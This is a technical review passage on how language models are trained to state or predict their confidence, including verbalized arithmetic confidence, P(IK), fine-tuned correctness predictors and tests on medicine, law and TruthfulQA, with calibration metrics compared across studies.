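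Fifty examples can't cover even half of the 109 training types. Lin and colleagues infer that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that the examples mostly helped it recognize the task. Their comparison gives prompting a slight advantage, however, because they averaged the prompted model's five most likely confidence figures, weighted by probability, but took only the most likely figure from the fine-tuned model. Averaging would have lowered the fine-tuned model's ECE on multi-answer questions from 0.164 to 0.146, and it matters more when a model has seen few examples.

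GPT-3 might also have learned a simple rule, such as giving lower confidence when the numbers are longer. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression's Brier score was 0.297 on multi-answer questions and 0.177 on multiplication and division. They report that GPT-3 did better on both, but that comparison uses scores from the word version. The number version beat the regression easily on multi-answer questions, but only narrowly on multiplication and division, where its ECE was slightly worse (0.190 against 0.185).

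The regression was also at a disadvantage because its training data contained no multiplication or division, so it couldn't learn how hard they were. GPT-3 had seen both many times in pre-training. The test is good evidence that GPT-3 used more than these three cues, but it doesn't show whether the model judged its own answer or had a broader sense of which questions are hard.

Copying its token probabilities doesn't explain GPT-3's stated confidence either. On multiplication and division, how well the stated confidence did on each question type correlated only moderately with how well the token probabilities did. Copying them would have improved GPT-3's Brier score on these questions.

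Lin and colleagues looked for the internal features more directly in GPT-3's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. They trained a simple linear model to predict from the embedding of a question and answer whether the answer was right. Its Brier score on multiplication and division was 0.140, better than that of the stated number. On multi-answer questions it scored 0.312, only a little better than the constant. The embeddings came from a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned to compare meanings, so they are indirect evidence about the original model. The embeddings could also have helped the linear model by indicating the question type, since some types are much harder than others.

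### How far the calibration carried over

Lin and colleagues also trained the model on multiplication and division, then tested it on addition and subtraction and on multi-answer questions. Its calibration carried over fairly well to addition and subtraction, where its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.170, compared with 0.201 for the constant baseline. On multi-answer questions, the Brier score rose to 0.363, much worse than stating 50% every time, and the ECE was 0.407, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.395.

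The accuracy shift was larger this time, from 18% to 57%, and the training targets rarely went above 50%. Lin and colleagues also suspect that the model writes only percentages that appeared in training. If so, it had few high percentages available for the easier questions. A training set for stated confidence therefore needs questions the model usually gets right as well as ones it usually gets wrong.

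Lin and colleagues describe their model as "moderately calibrated under distribution shift". The original multi-answer test supports this for a shift that greatly raises accuracy, but the reversed experiment shows that whether calibration holds depends on the training data. Neither experiment provides much evidence about new subjects, since every question was still short arithmetic. Lin and colleagues list history, biology, forecasting and long answers as areas for future tests.

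The researchers also cared about the result because they wanted models to be honest, meaning that they report their internal states accurately. They argued that a model with good calibration on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. But targets based on question types weaken this argument, because a model could be well calibrated by giving low confidence on long division, where it usually fails, without assessing whether a particular answer is right.

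Later work tested similar targets outside arithmetic. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) grouped similar questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and trained Mistral-7B to state its accuracy on each group. On a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, its average confidence was 29.9% for both kinds. Without this training, the model gave 76% on answerable questions and 67% on unanswerable ones when simply asked for its confidence. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result fits a model that learns each group's average and ignores differences between questions within the group.

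Group averages are less noisy than marks of right or wrong on single answers. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) used group averages to train a separate, smaller model that reads a question and answer and predicts the chance that the answer is right. Calibration was better overall than when they trained on individual marks. Other researchers have instead averaged over many sampled answers to the same question, which gives each question its own target.

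## A 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict what it knows

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models on targets of this kind. The models learned to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, after reading a question and before writing anything, so P(IK) applies to the question rather than to a particular answer.

Most of the results come from a model with 52 billion parameters. Results from three smaller models, the smallest with 800 million, show the effect of size. None of the four models had gone through post-training, which can damage calibration.

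### Labels from thirty samples

To make the labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "IK" and 10 times with the label "IDK", for "I don't know". They trained with the logarithmic score, so the total penalty for predicting *q* on this question is

$$-20\ln q - 10\ln(1-q).$$

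This is lowest at *q* = 2/3, the share of right answers. In the GPT-3 arithmetic experiment, every question of a given type had the same target, but here two trivia questions on the same topic can have very different targets, so recognizing the topic isn't enough to predict the target. Labels from 30 samples are still noisy, and Kadavath and colleagues found that training on them required unusually large batches of 7,680 examples.

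An extra output layer computes P(IK) as a single probability from the model's internal activity at the last token of the question. Training adjusts this layer and all the model's other weights. Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking the model to write how confidently it could answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this would let examples in the prompt help it on new tasks, but set the idea aside after early experiments showed no major gains.

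The share of a model's sampled answers that are right doesn't always measure what it knows. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 experiment, suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its training target will be about 75% even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

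### From trivia to stories, code and mathematics

Kadavath and colleagues first trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. On new questions from the same set, the larger models were very well calibrated. They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on four other tasks:

- arithmetic, from "4 plus 9" to "622 * 363 - 596"
- LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a story passage
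- Python functions from GitHub, which the model has to complete so that they pass a test
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, which the model solves with written reasoning.

For comparison, they trained another copy on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together, which left only GSM8K to test whether this copy's P(IK) carries over to a new task.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
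|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the model had a Brier score of 0.431 on LAMBADA, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always saying 50%, because its P(IK) was far too low on nearly every passage. Including LAMBADA in the training fixed this, but that is an in-domain result.

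On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model had a higher AUROC than on trivia itself but a worse Brier score. It could rank arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but the probabilities it assigned were inaccurate. The ranking may have been easy, because problems with longer numbers are usually harder. A good AUROC could therefore reflect how difficult the problems are for any model. Kadavath and colleagues examined this possibility separately, using two models with different pre-training.

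The Brier scores in the table penalize some of the moderate predictions that the model is trained to make. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 samples were right, and scored P(IK) against that yes-or-no label. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the correct P(IK) is 60%, but that prediction receives a penalty of 0.16, while an exaggerated 100% receives no penalty.

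Kadavath and colleagues point out another problem with GSM8K. The model failed most of the questions, so it could get a good Brier score with little skill by giving them all a low P(IK). If it knew a fifth of the answers, for instance, predicting 0% every time would score 0.20, the same as the trivia-trained model. The rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 is better evidence, because predicting the same value every time would give an AUROC of 0.5.

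After training only on trivia, the model was usually underconfident on new tasks, including GSM8K. Training on four tasks improved its calibration on GSM8K but left it overconfident on that task. A developer therefore couldn't correct P(IK) on unfamiliar questions with a fixed rule, such as raising every estimate slightly, because the right correction depends on what the training covered.

### Variety or resemblance

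The GSM8K result is early evidence that varied training data helps confidence carry over to new questions. But arithmetic and Python are closer to math word problems than trivia is, so the improvement may have come from this resemblance rather than from variety. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had only one test set outside the four training tasks.

An older experiment on much smaller models controlled for this better. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) used a model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict when the model's answers were wrong, using the lengths of the passage and answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version of the classifier on a single question set and another on the same number of examples, half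 of them from a second set. They tested both versions on a mix of questions from the first set and a third set that neither was trained on, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the second and third sets from five.

Kamath and colleagues measured what share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct, if it declined those it was least confident about. It could answer 48.2% using the model's own highest probability as its confidence, 53.7% using the classifier trained on one set, and 56.1% using the classifier trained on two. The gain from variety here is small, but it doesn't depend on extra data or on one convenient pairing. Later researchers also tested varied training on stated confidence.

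More data of the same kind doesn't seem to be a substitute. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal like P(IK) in six newer open models without changing their weights. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each question, then averaged the activity separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. A new question's score is its position along the line between these two averages. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. A few thousand trivia questions worked as well as nearly 50,000. On GSM8K, the scores predicted correct answers at close to chance, however many trivia questions went into the averages.

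The scores carried over much better to other subjects. With the line drawn from TriviaQA, AUROC across the six models ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in and from 0.78 to 0.86 for simple arithmetic, but only from 0.50 to 0.60 for the word problems in GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same contrast between easy arithmetic and word problems with a different method and much older models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one experiment.

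Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to repeating the original training. They trained Qwen-14B to predict P(IK), using only science questions from the ARC dataset. On another set of science questions, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.92 after training on that set directly. On questions that require common sense about a short text, AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.88 after direct training. On GSM8K, it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.69 after training on GSM8K.

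Lang and colleagues conclude that P(IK) generalizes across tasks and difficulties, but their GSM8K figure contradicts this for mathematics. Their setup may have made that test harder, however. They turned every task into judging whether a proposed answer was correct, so a model that guessed was right half the time, and they labeled each question from a single response. Many of the "IK" labels on difficult problems would therefore have come from lucky guesses.

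### Larger models and longer reasoning

In the Anthropic experiments, P(IK) carried over to new tasks better in larger models. When trained only on trivia, larger models generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Their calibration also tended to be better, with the clear exception of LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were so difficult.

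Size has helped less reliably in newer models that state their chances of success when asked, without being trained to do so. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

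*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, found smaller models more overconfident. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. The models were prompted for these predictions, not trained to make them, so the results don't show how well P(IK) training would work at today's scale. They do show that a capable model won't necessarily forecast its own success well without such training.

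Success is also harder to predict for models that reason at length before answering, because much of what decides the outcome happens after the forecast. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict its success on math problems before it began to write. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible classifier reached 0.76 at high effort, so the internal activity still contained some information that the linear classifier couldn't use.

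### Source documents and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, although they had trained it only on questions without supporting text. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. This suggests that the model had learned more than which trivia is obscure.

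The effect held on average across TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles. Shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. This result is evidence against the idea that any long text would raise P(IK). But all the articles were relevant, so the experiment didn't test whether P(IK) would stay low when an article didn't help answer the question.

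Kadavath and colleagues added part or all of a worked solution to GSM8K math problems. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. The rise was more consistent in the model trained on four tasks than in the one trained on trivia. They then gave the four-task model incorrect hints taken from the 52-billion-parameter model's own failed attempts. P(IK) was lower than with correct hints, but the incorrect ones still partly misled the model. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered P(IK).

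These results show which way P(IK) moved. After a rise from 18% to 78%, the new estimate is well calibrated only if the model answers about 78% of such questions correctly when given the article. Kadavath and colleagues didn't report that comparison for articles or hints.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) later measured how well calibrated newer models' stated confidence was when the prompt included documents. It found that calibration got worse when all ten documents were unhelpful, but was very good when one of the ten contained the answer. Doubling the number of documents by adding unhelpful ones made no significant difference.

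In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found models more easily misled than the earlier study did. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer, then added two irrelevant passages. Average confidence went up, while AUROC fell by 9% for one model and 16% for the other. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same and ECE rose by roughly a third. Liu and colleagues had another model write the distracting passages for the experiment, which may explain why they did more harm than the earlier study's unhelpful documents.

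## Fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained models to rate finished answers, whereas P(IK) is a rating of the question made before the model answers. The training data were single answers marked right or wrong. They studied how much of the model has to change, how many marked answers the training needs, and whether the confidence ratings stay reliable on unfamiliar questions. They trained six models: Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each.

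They first checked whether prompting alone was enough. On MMLU questions without options, prompted confidence had a high ECE, which did not improve in more capable models. AUROC improved slightly, but the best untrained model still fell far short of the worst trained one, even though the untrained group included the newer LLaMA-3. Sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement could give good calibration, but it separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly.

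### From an answer to a probability

The training data came from 16 datasets, mostly on science, common sense and reading comprehension. The model answered about 20,000 of their questions once each, choosing the most likely token at every step.

A program then graded the multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. For written answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the question and judged whether the model's answer was equivalent to the reference answer. Kapoor and colleagues compared its grades with their own on five MMLU subjects. Accuracy calculated from its grades differed from accuracy calculated from theirs by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by almost 15 in anatomy and elementary math. GPT-4 was closer, at 4.5 points, but they chose the cheaper grader. Searching for the reference answer's wording instead gave a difference of 16.8 points.

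Grading errors of this size could change ECE by a similar amount. GPT-3.5 graded both the training and test answers, so a model could also look well calibrated by learning which answers GPT-3.5 tends to mark correct.

Next, a predictor was trained on the graded answers to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The last step was temperature scaling, fitted on 2,000 graded answers held out from training. Because the predictor has only two classes, "right" and "wrong", a temperature above 1 moves every confidence figure towards 50% and a temperature below 1 moves it away, but neither can move a figure across 50%. Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a predictor that gives 70% confidence to answers that are mostly wrong.

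### Frozen features and adapters

Kapoor and colleagues compared three predictors. The simplest was a small neural network trained on the frozen model's last-layer activations after the question and answer. The second added low-rank adapters, so training could also change how the model processed the text. For the third, they also used adapters, but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct and took the probabilities of its two possible replies.

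On multiple-choice MMLU, the network on frozen features was enough to beat the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, good results required both the adapters and the question phrased in words.

The difference probably comes from what the last layer contains. A model turns its last-layer activity directly into probabilities for the next token. In multiple choice, the probability of the chosen letter already predicts fairly well whether the answer is right, so a small network has a useful signal to use. In open-ended answers, token probabilities also reflect wording, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the average token probability generally did not predict correctness. Adapters can change the earlier layers so that the model does more to check the answer.

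Two further experiments support this explanation. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings from other models did about as well as those using the frozen features, so the frozen features offered little information beyond what was in the text. In the other experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so the model could learn only which questions it tended to get wrong. Even with adapters, it did no better than the frozen-feature network, and much worse than a model trained on the real answers.

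### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Training with adapters included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Let *p* be the original model's probabilities for the next token, *q* the trained model's, and *m* their average. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m),$$

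where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Using KL directly between *p* and *q*, in either direction, worked less well.

Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 without, 0.716 with). The models learned to rank answers either way, but their confidence figures were much less accurate without the penalty.

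Overtraining is a plausible cause. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 16 passes through the data. A model that has memorized the grades can keep improving its training score by moving its confidence towards 0% and 100%, but it will still misjudge new answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a similar predictor on Qwen3-8B with a single pass through about 10,000 graded answers. They used the ordinary logarithmic loss and chose the batch size carefully. The predictor's ECE on new questions from the same dataset was mostly between 0.02 and 0.04.

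The penalty can also limit changes to the model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues didn't need it for this, because they used the original weights to answer and the adapted weights only to judge, which requires switching between two versions of the model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used one adapted model for both jobs, so that it could flag invented names, dates and citations as it wrote them. Penalizing drift kept the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged, and the model still detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.89.

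### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Kapoor and colleagues varied the training set from 200 graded answers to the full 20,000 and tested each predictor on open-ended MMLU. Training on about 1,000 answers was enough to beat both the untrained true-or-false prompt and the sampling method. Calibration and discrimination kept improving with more data, but more slowly after about 5,000 answers.

Training therefore beat two weak baselines on one test once it had 1,000 graded answers, which doesn't guarantee a particular level of calibration. The 1,000 also excludes the graded answers used to fit the temperature, which numbered 2,000 in the main experiment.

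Simpler predictors can need even fewer graded answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the frozen features of Qwen3-8B. AUROC reached a useful level with 128 to 256 graded answers, and more data added little for the strongest features. But these tests were in-domain, whereas Kapoor and colleagues tested on MMLU, which was absent from their training data.

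### Subjects, formats and unanswerable questions

The 16 training datasets contained almost no social science, yet the adapter model's confidence was about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. Since all of MMLU was new to the predictor, this comparison shows that a missing subject did little extra harm, but not how much performance the predictor lost by moving to a new dataset.

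*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) later tested these changes separately on medical questions. Moving a linear probe to another medical specialty lowered its AUROC by only about 0.03, while changing the style of language lowered it by about 0.10. Moving the probe to another set of medical questions had uneven effects, and the study concludes that such probes are not yet reliable across datasets. Subject is therefore a poor predictor of whether confidence will carry over.

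To test transfer between answer formats, Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. The predictor that used adapters and the question in words did almost as well in the new format as one trained on that format. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder. In that direction, the frozen-feature network failed to generalize, while the adapter model trained on multiple choice beat even a frozen-feature network trained on open-ended answers.

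Obeso and colleagues found a similar imbalance with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on short trivia answers. But when tested on long answers, trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Training on trivia because it is easier to grade can therefore produce a probe that does worse on long answers.

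Kapoor and colleagues also tested questions with no known answer. The adapter model gave these lower confidence than the untrained prompt did, and it remained well calibrated on answerable questions from the same dataset. This is encouraging, but a user would need the confidence on unanswerable questions to be close to zero, and lower confidence may not be that low.

The hardest test used 62 easy programming problems from a coding competition site, and the training data contained no code. The table compares the untrained true-or-false prompt with the adapter model.

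| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Training improved AUROC for all three models but worsened ECE for two of them. LLaMA-2-7B solved only two problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain. The two Mistral models solved 17 and 13, which makes their results better evidence that the ability to rank answers carried over to code.

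The confidence figures were far too high. If LLaMA-2-7B was overconfident at every confidence level, its confidence after training averaged about 50% on problems it almost never solved. Assigning 0% confidence to every answer would have given an ECE of 0.03. Kapoor and colleagues had fitted the temperature on their original mixture of questions, so it couldn't correct for the much lower accuracy on code.

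### Results on newer models

LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023. Xiao and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using adapters and a yes-or-no question. They trained Qwen3-8B on MMLU answers from eight models and tested it on TriviaQA. They could use other models' answers because a predictor can also learn to judge answers it didn't write. Qwen3-8B separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 against 0.023).

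As in the coding test, the ranking carried over better than the confidence figures. This time, correcting the figures took little data. Xiao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from the old confidence figures to the observed accuracy, using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers. ECE fell to 0.031 and AUROC stayed the same. Unlike temperature scaling, such a curve can move confidence across 50%.

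Some newer models also leave less room for improvement. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B's untrained yes-or-no confidence had an AUROC of 0.861, and a predictor trained on its graded answers reached 0.876. The training mainly helped calibration, lowering ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. Llama3-70B gained much more, going from an untrained AUROC of 0.584 to 0.849 with the predictor trained on all eight models.

Frozen features have looked better in later work than they did with LLaMA-2. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes with adapters on Llama-3.3-70B for detecting invented details in long answers, and adapters did only slightly better. AUROC, which does not measure calibration, was 0.87 for probes and 0.90 for adapters, and 0.87 and 0.91 on medical prompts held out from training.

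The design of the frozen-feature network may explain part of the earlier failure. Srey and colleagues tested probes on seven datasets and three question formats, using models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The probes did clearly worse on new datasets, especially in a new format. More complex networks generally transferred worse than linear probes, and the full internal activity lost much of its advantage over more compact measures, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. Kapoor and colleagues had used a non-linear network on the full last-layer activity, which these results suggest transfers poorly.

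Models that reason at length are a harder case. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained predictors on up to 10,000 graded answers from each of six such models, covering mathematics, medicine, law, finance and general reasoning, then tested the predictors on different datasets from the same fields. The best average AUROC, 0.672, came from a separate text model that read the written reasoning, and the best average ECE, 0.148, came from another method.

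The reasoning models stayed frozen while all these predictors were trained, so the experiment doesn't rule out better results with adapters. But the predictors were still only moderately good at recognizing mistakes, even though the training questions covered every field in the test and there were ten times as many graded answers as the 1,000 considered here, so more graded answers alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

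### Whether people used the confidence

Kapoor and colleagues also recruited 181 people online to answer 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions each, with help from a model. About 20 people took part in each version of the experiment. In the main versions, participants saw the answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct and a confidence figure from the trained predictor, an untrained prompt or a random number generator.

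With the trained predictor, people accepted the model's answer more often when its confidence was higher. They generally didn't adjust their decisions to the random figures. Most of the untrained prompt's figures were close together, so they were of little use in deciding which answers to accept.

This sensitivity to confidence did not noticeably raise average accuracy. The weakest participants benefited most from the confidence figures, but the largest difference in accuracy was between people who had the model's answers and people who had no help. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with about 20 people per version, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

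Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could discover that the random figures were useless. This may be why they ignored the figures. People who use a model for real medical or legal questions seldom get such prompt feedback, so they could trust a badly calibrated figure for much longer.

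## Training on three question sets and testing on medicine, law and misconceptions

Users see the probabilities calculated by the predictors in the previous section only if a developer displays them. Steyvers and colleagues instead trained models to write a confidence figure beside each answer, then tested them on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions from datasets not used in training. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether training models to state their confidence carries over to new domains.

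They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They tested the models out of domain on MetaMedQA's questions about clinical cases, 25 multiple-choice tasks from LegalBench, and a version of TruthfulQA that offers one true answer and one popular false belief.

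### Labels from agreement among samples

Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question and measured self-consistency, the share of those answers that matched the most common one. The raw share is a poor label because it can be much higher than the accuracy. In their example from MMLU-Pro, when eight of the ten answers agree, the most common answer is right only 35% of the time.

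They therefore replaced each agreement score with the accuracy observed at that level. The target confidence is

$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where *s* is the agreement on the question, *a*(*s*) is the share of right answers among all questions in the dataset with that agreement, and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The model learned to write the most common answer followed by this figure. The noise is there because ten samples produce only a handful of different scores. Without it, the trained model's confidence figures bunched around a few values.

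Converting agreement scores to accuracy matters more than the noise. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement scores, its ECE on new MMLU-Pro questions was 0.31, compared with 0.05 after training on converted scores. The raw scores themselves had an ECE of 0.32 on those questions, so the model seems to have learned the overconfidence in its labels. Raw agreement can still be a sensible target if the aim is to describe how much a model's answers vary. Developers can measure agreement without reference answers, but to convert it to accuracy they still have to grade the model's answers to the training questions.

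These labels are more specific than those in the GPT-3 arithmetic experiment, but two questions from the same dataset with the same level of agreement still get nearly the same target, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. The labels can teach a model to recognize answers it might change on another attempt, but they help much less with a false belief that it repeats all ten times.

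All ten samples agreed on many questions, so Steyvers and colleagues discarded enough of these to even out the levels of agreement. This gave the model a larger share of uncertain examples but left a harder set of questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 54% of all MMLU-Pro questions, but on only 31% in the reduced test set. The figure fell from 46% to 23% on GSM8K, where the model had to answer with only a number, and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. The researchers kept every question in TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA, so testing on new domains also meant testing on questions the model usually got right.

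### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on all three sets together. The first three rows are in-domain and the last three out-of-domain.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
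| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

The in-domain gains are large. When the model trained on GSM8K alone, its ECE there fell even further, from 0.75 to 0.04. Using a single response, the trained model also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement among ten samples did, which saves users the cost of repeated sampling. The ten-sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

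*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found a similar in-domain jump across several models and datasets, with the correlation between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain from training, because the first figure uses confidence that the untrained models stated in words, while the second uses confidence read by a linear probe.

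AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06 on all three out-of-domain sets, and the LegalBench gain was not statistically significant in the first version of the paper. ECE fell on MetaMedQA and LegalBench but rose on TruthfulQA.

### Why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA

Before training, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.91 and 0.96 in every row of the table. We would expect this from a model that states a little over 90% confidence whatever the question, and Steyvers and colleagues did find that its stated confidence clustered at 85%, 90% and 95%. Its ECE on a question set therefore mostly reflects how far its accuracy falls below its usual stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was fairly low because it answered 81% of the questions correctly. After training, the model no longer stated about the same confidence on every question, which improved calibration where accuracy was far below 90%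 and worsened it where accuracy was close to 90%.

As in the GPT-3 experiment, the trained model raised its confidence on easier questions that it had not trained on, rather than stating one new confidence level every time. If the training questions were as hard as the in-domain test questions, the average target was about 32%. Stating 32% every time would give an ECE of 0.46 on TruthfulQA, 0.36 on MetaMedQA and 0.30 on LegalBench, much worse than the trained model's scores. The trained model's ECE on TruthfulQA implies that its average confidence there was at least 60%.

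Its confidence level was still off. One likely reason is that the same amount of agreement among answers implies a different chance of being correct on each question set. A model that picks at random is right half the time on TruthfulQA's two options but only a tenth of the time on MMLU-Pro's ten. The 35% that corresponds to eight matching answers on MMLU-Pro is therefore probably far too low for TruthfulQA. A model could still recognize which answers are less reliable on a new question set but give them the wrong percentages.

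The way researchers average the confidence bins also affects how well calibration appears to transfer. In the first version of their paper, Steyvers and colleagues gave every bin equal weight. By that measure, training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14 on MetaMedQA and from 0.17 to 0.15 on TruthfulQA. The revised version uses standard ECE, which weights each bin by the number of answers in it. The improvement on MetaMedQA shrinks to 0.05, and error on TruthfulQA rises instead of falling. The untrained model gave nearly all its answers high confidence, so equal weighting gave its few low-confidence answers a large influence on the result. Standard ECE better describes the error a user would typically encounter.

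The revised paper adds a measure of how much a confidence figure tells the user. Let *Z* record whether an answer is right and *B* the bin its confidence falls in. The measure is

$$\frac{H(Z) - H(Z \mid B)}{H(Z)},$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, and *H*(*Z* | *B*) is the uncertainty left once the confidence is known. The result is 0 if confidence reveals nothing and 1 if it settles the matter. After training it was 0.19 on TruthfulQA, 0.13 on MetaMedQA and 0.07 on LegalBench, up from 0.08, 0.10 and 0.01. TruthfulQA had the largest gain even though its ECE got worse. But on all three sets, more than four-fifths of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right remained.

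Llama-3.1-70B showed much the same split. Its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on MetaMedQA and from 0.34 to 0.08 on LegalBench, but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on MetaMedQA, but only from 0.66 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Before training, Llama's stated confidence also appears to have been around 90% on every set, which probably explains its low initial ECE on TruthfulQA.

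### How new the new domains were

The medical and legal test questions came from new datasets, but the models had already trained on some health and law questions, because MMLU-Pro's 14 fields include both subjects. All three out-of-domain sets were multiple-choice, like MMLU-Pro. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new datasets better than it tests transfer to unfamiliar subjects or answer formats.

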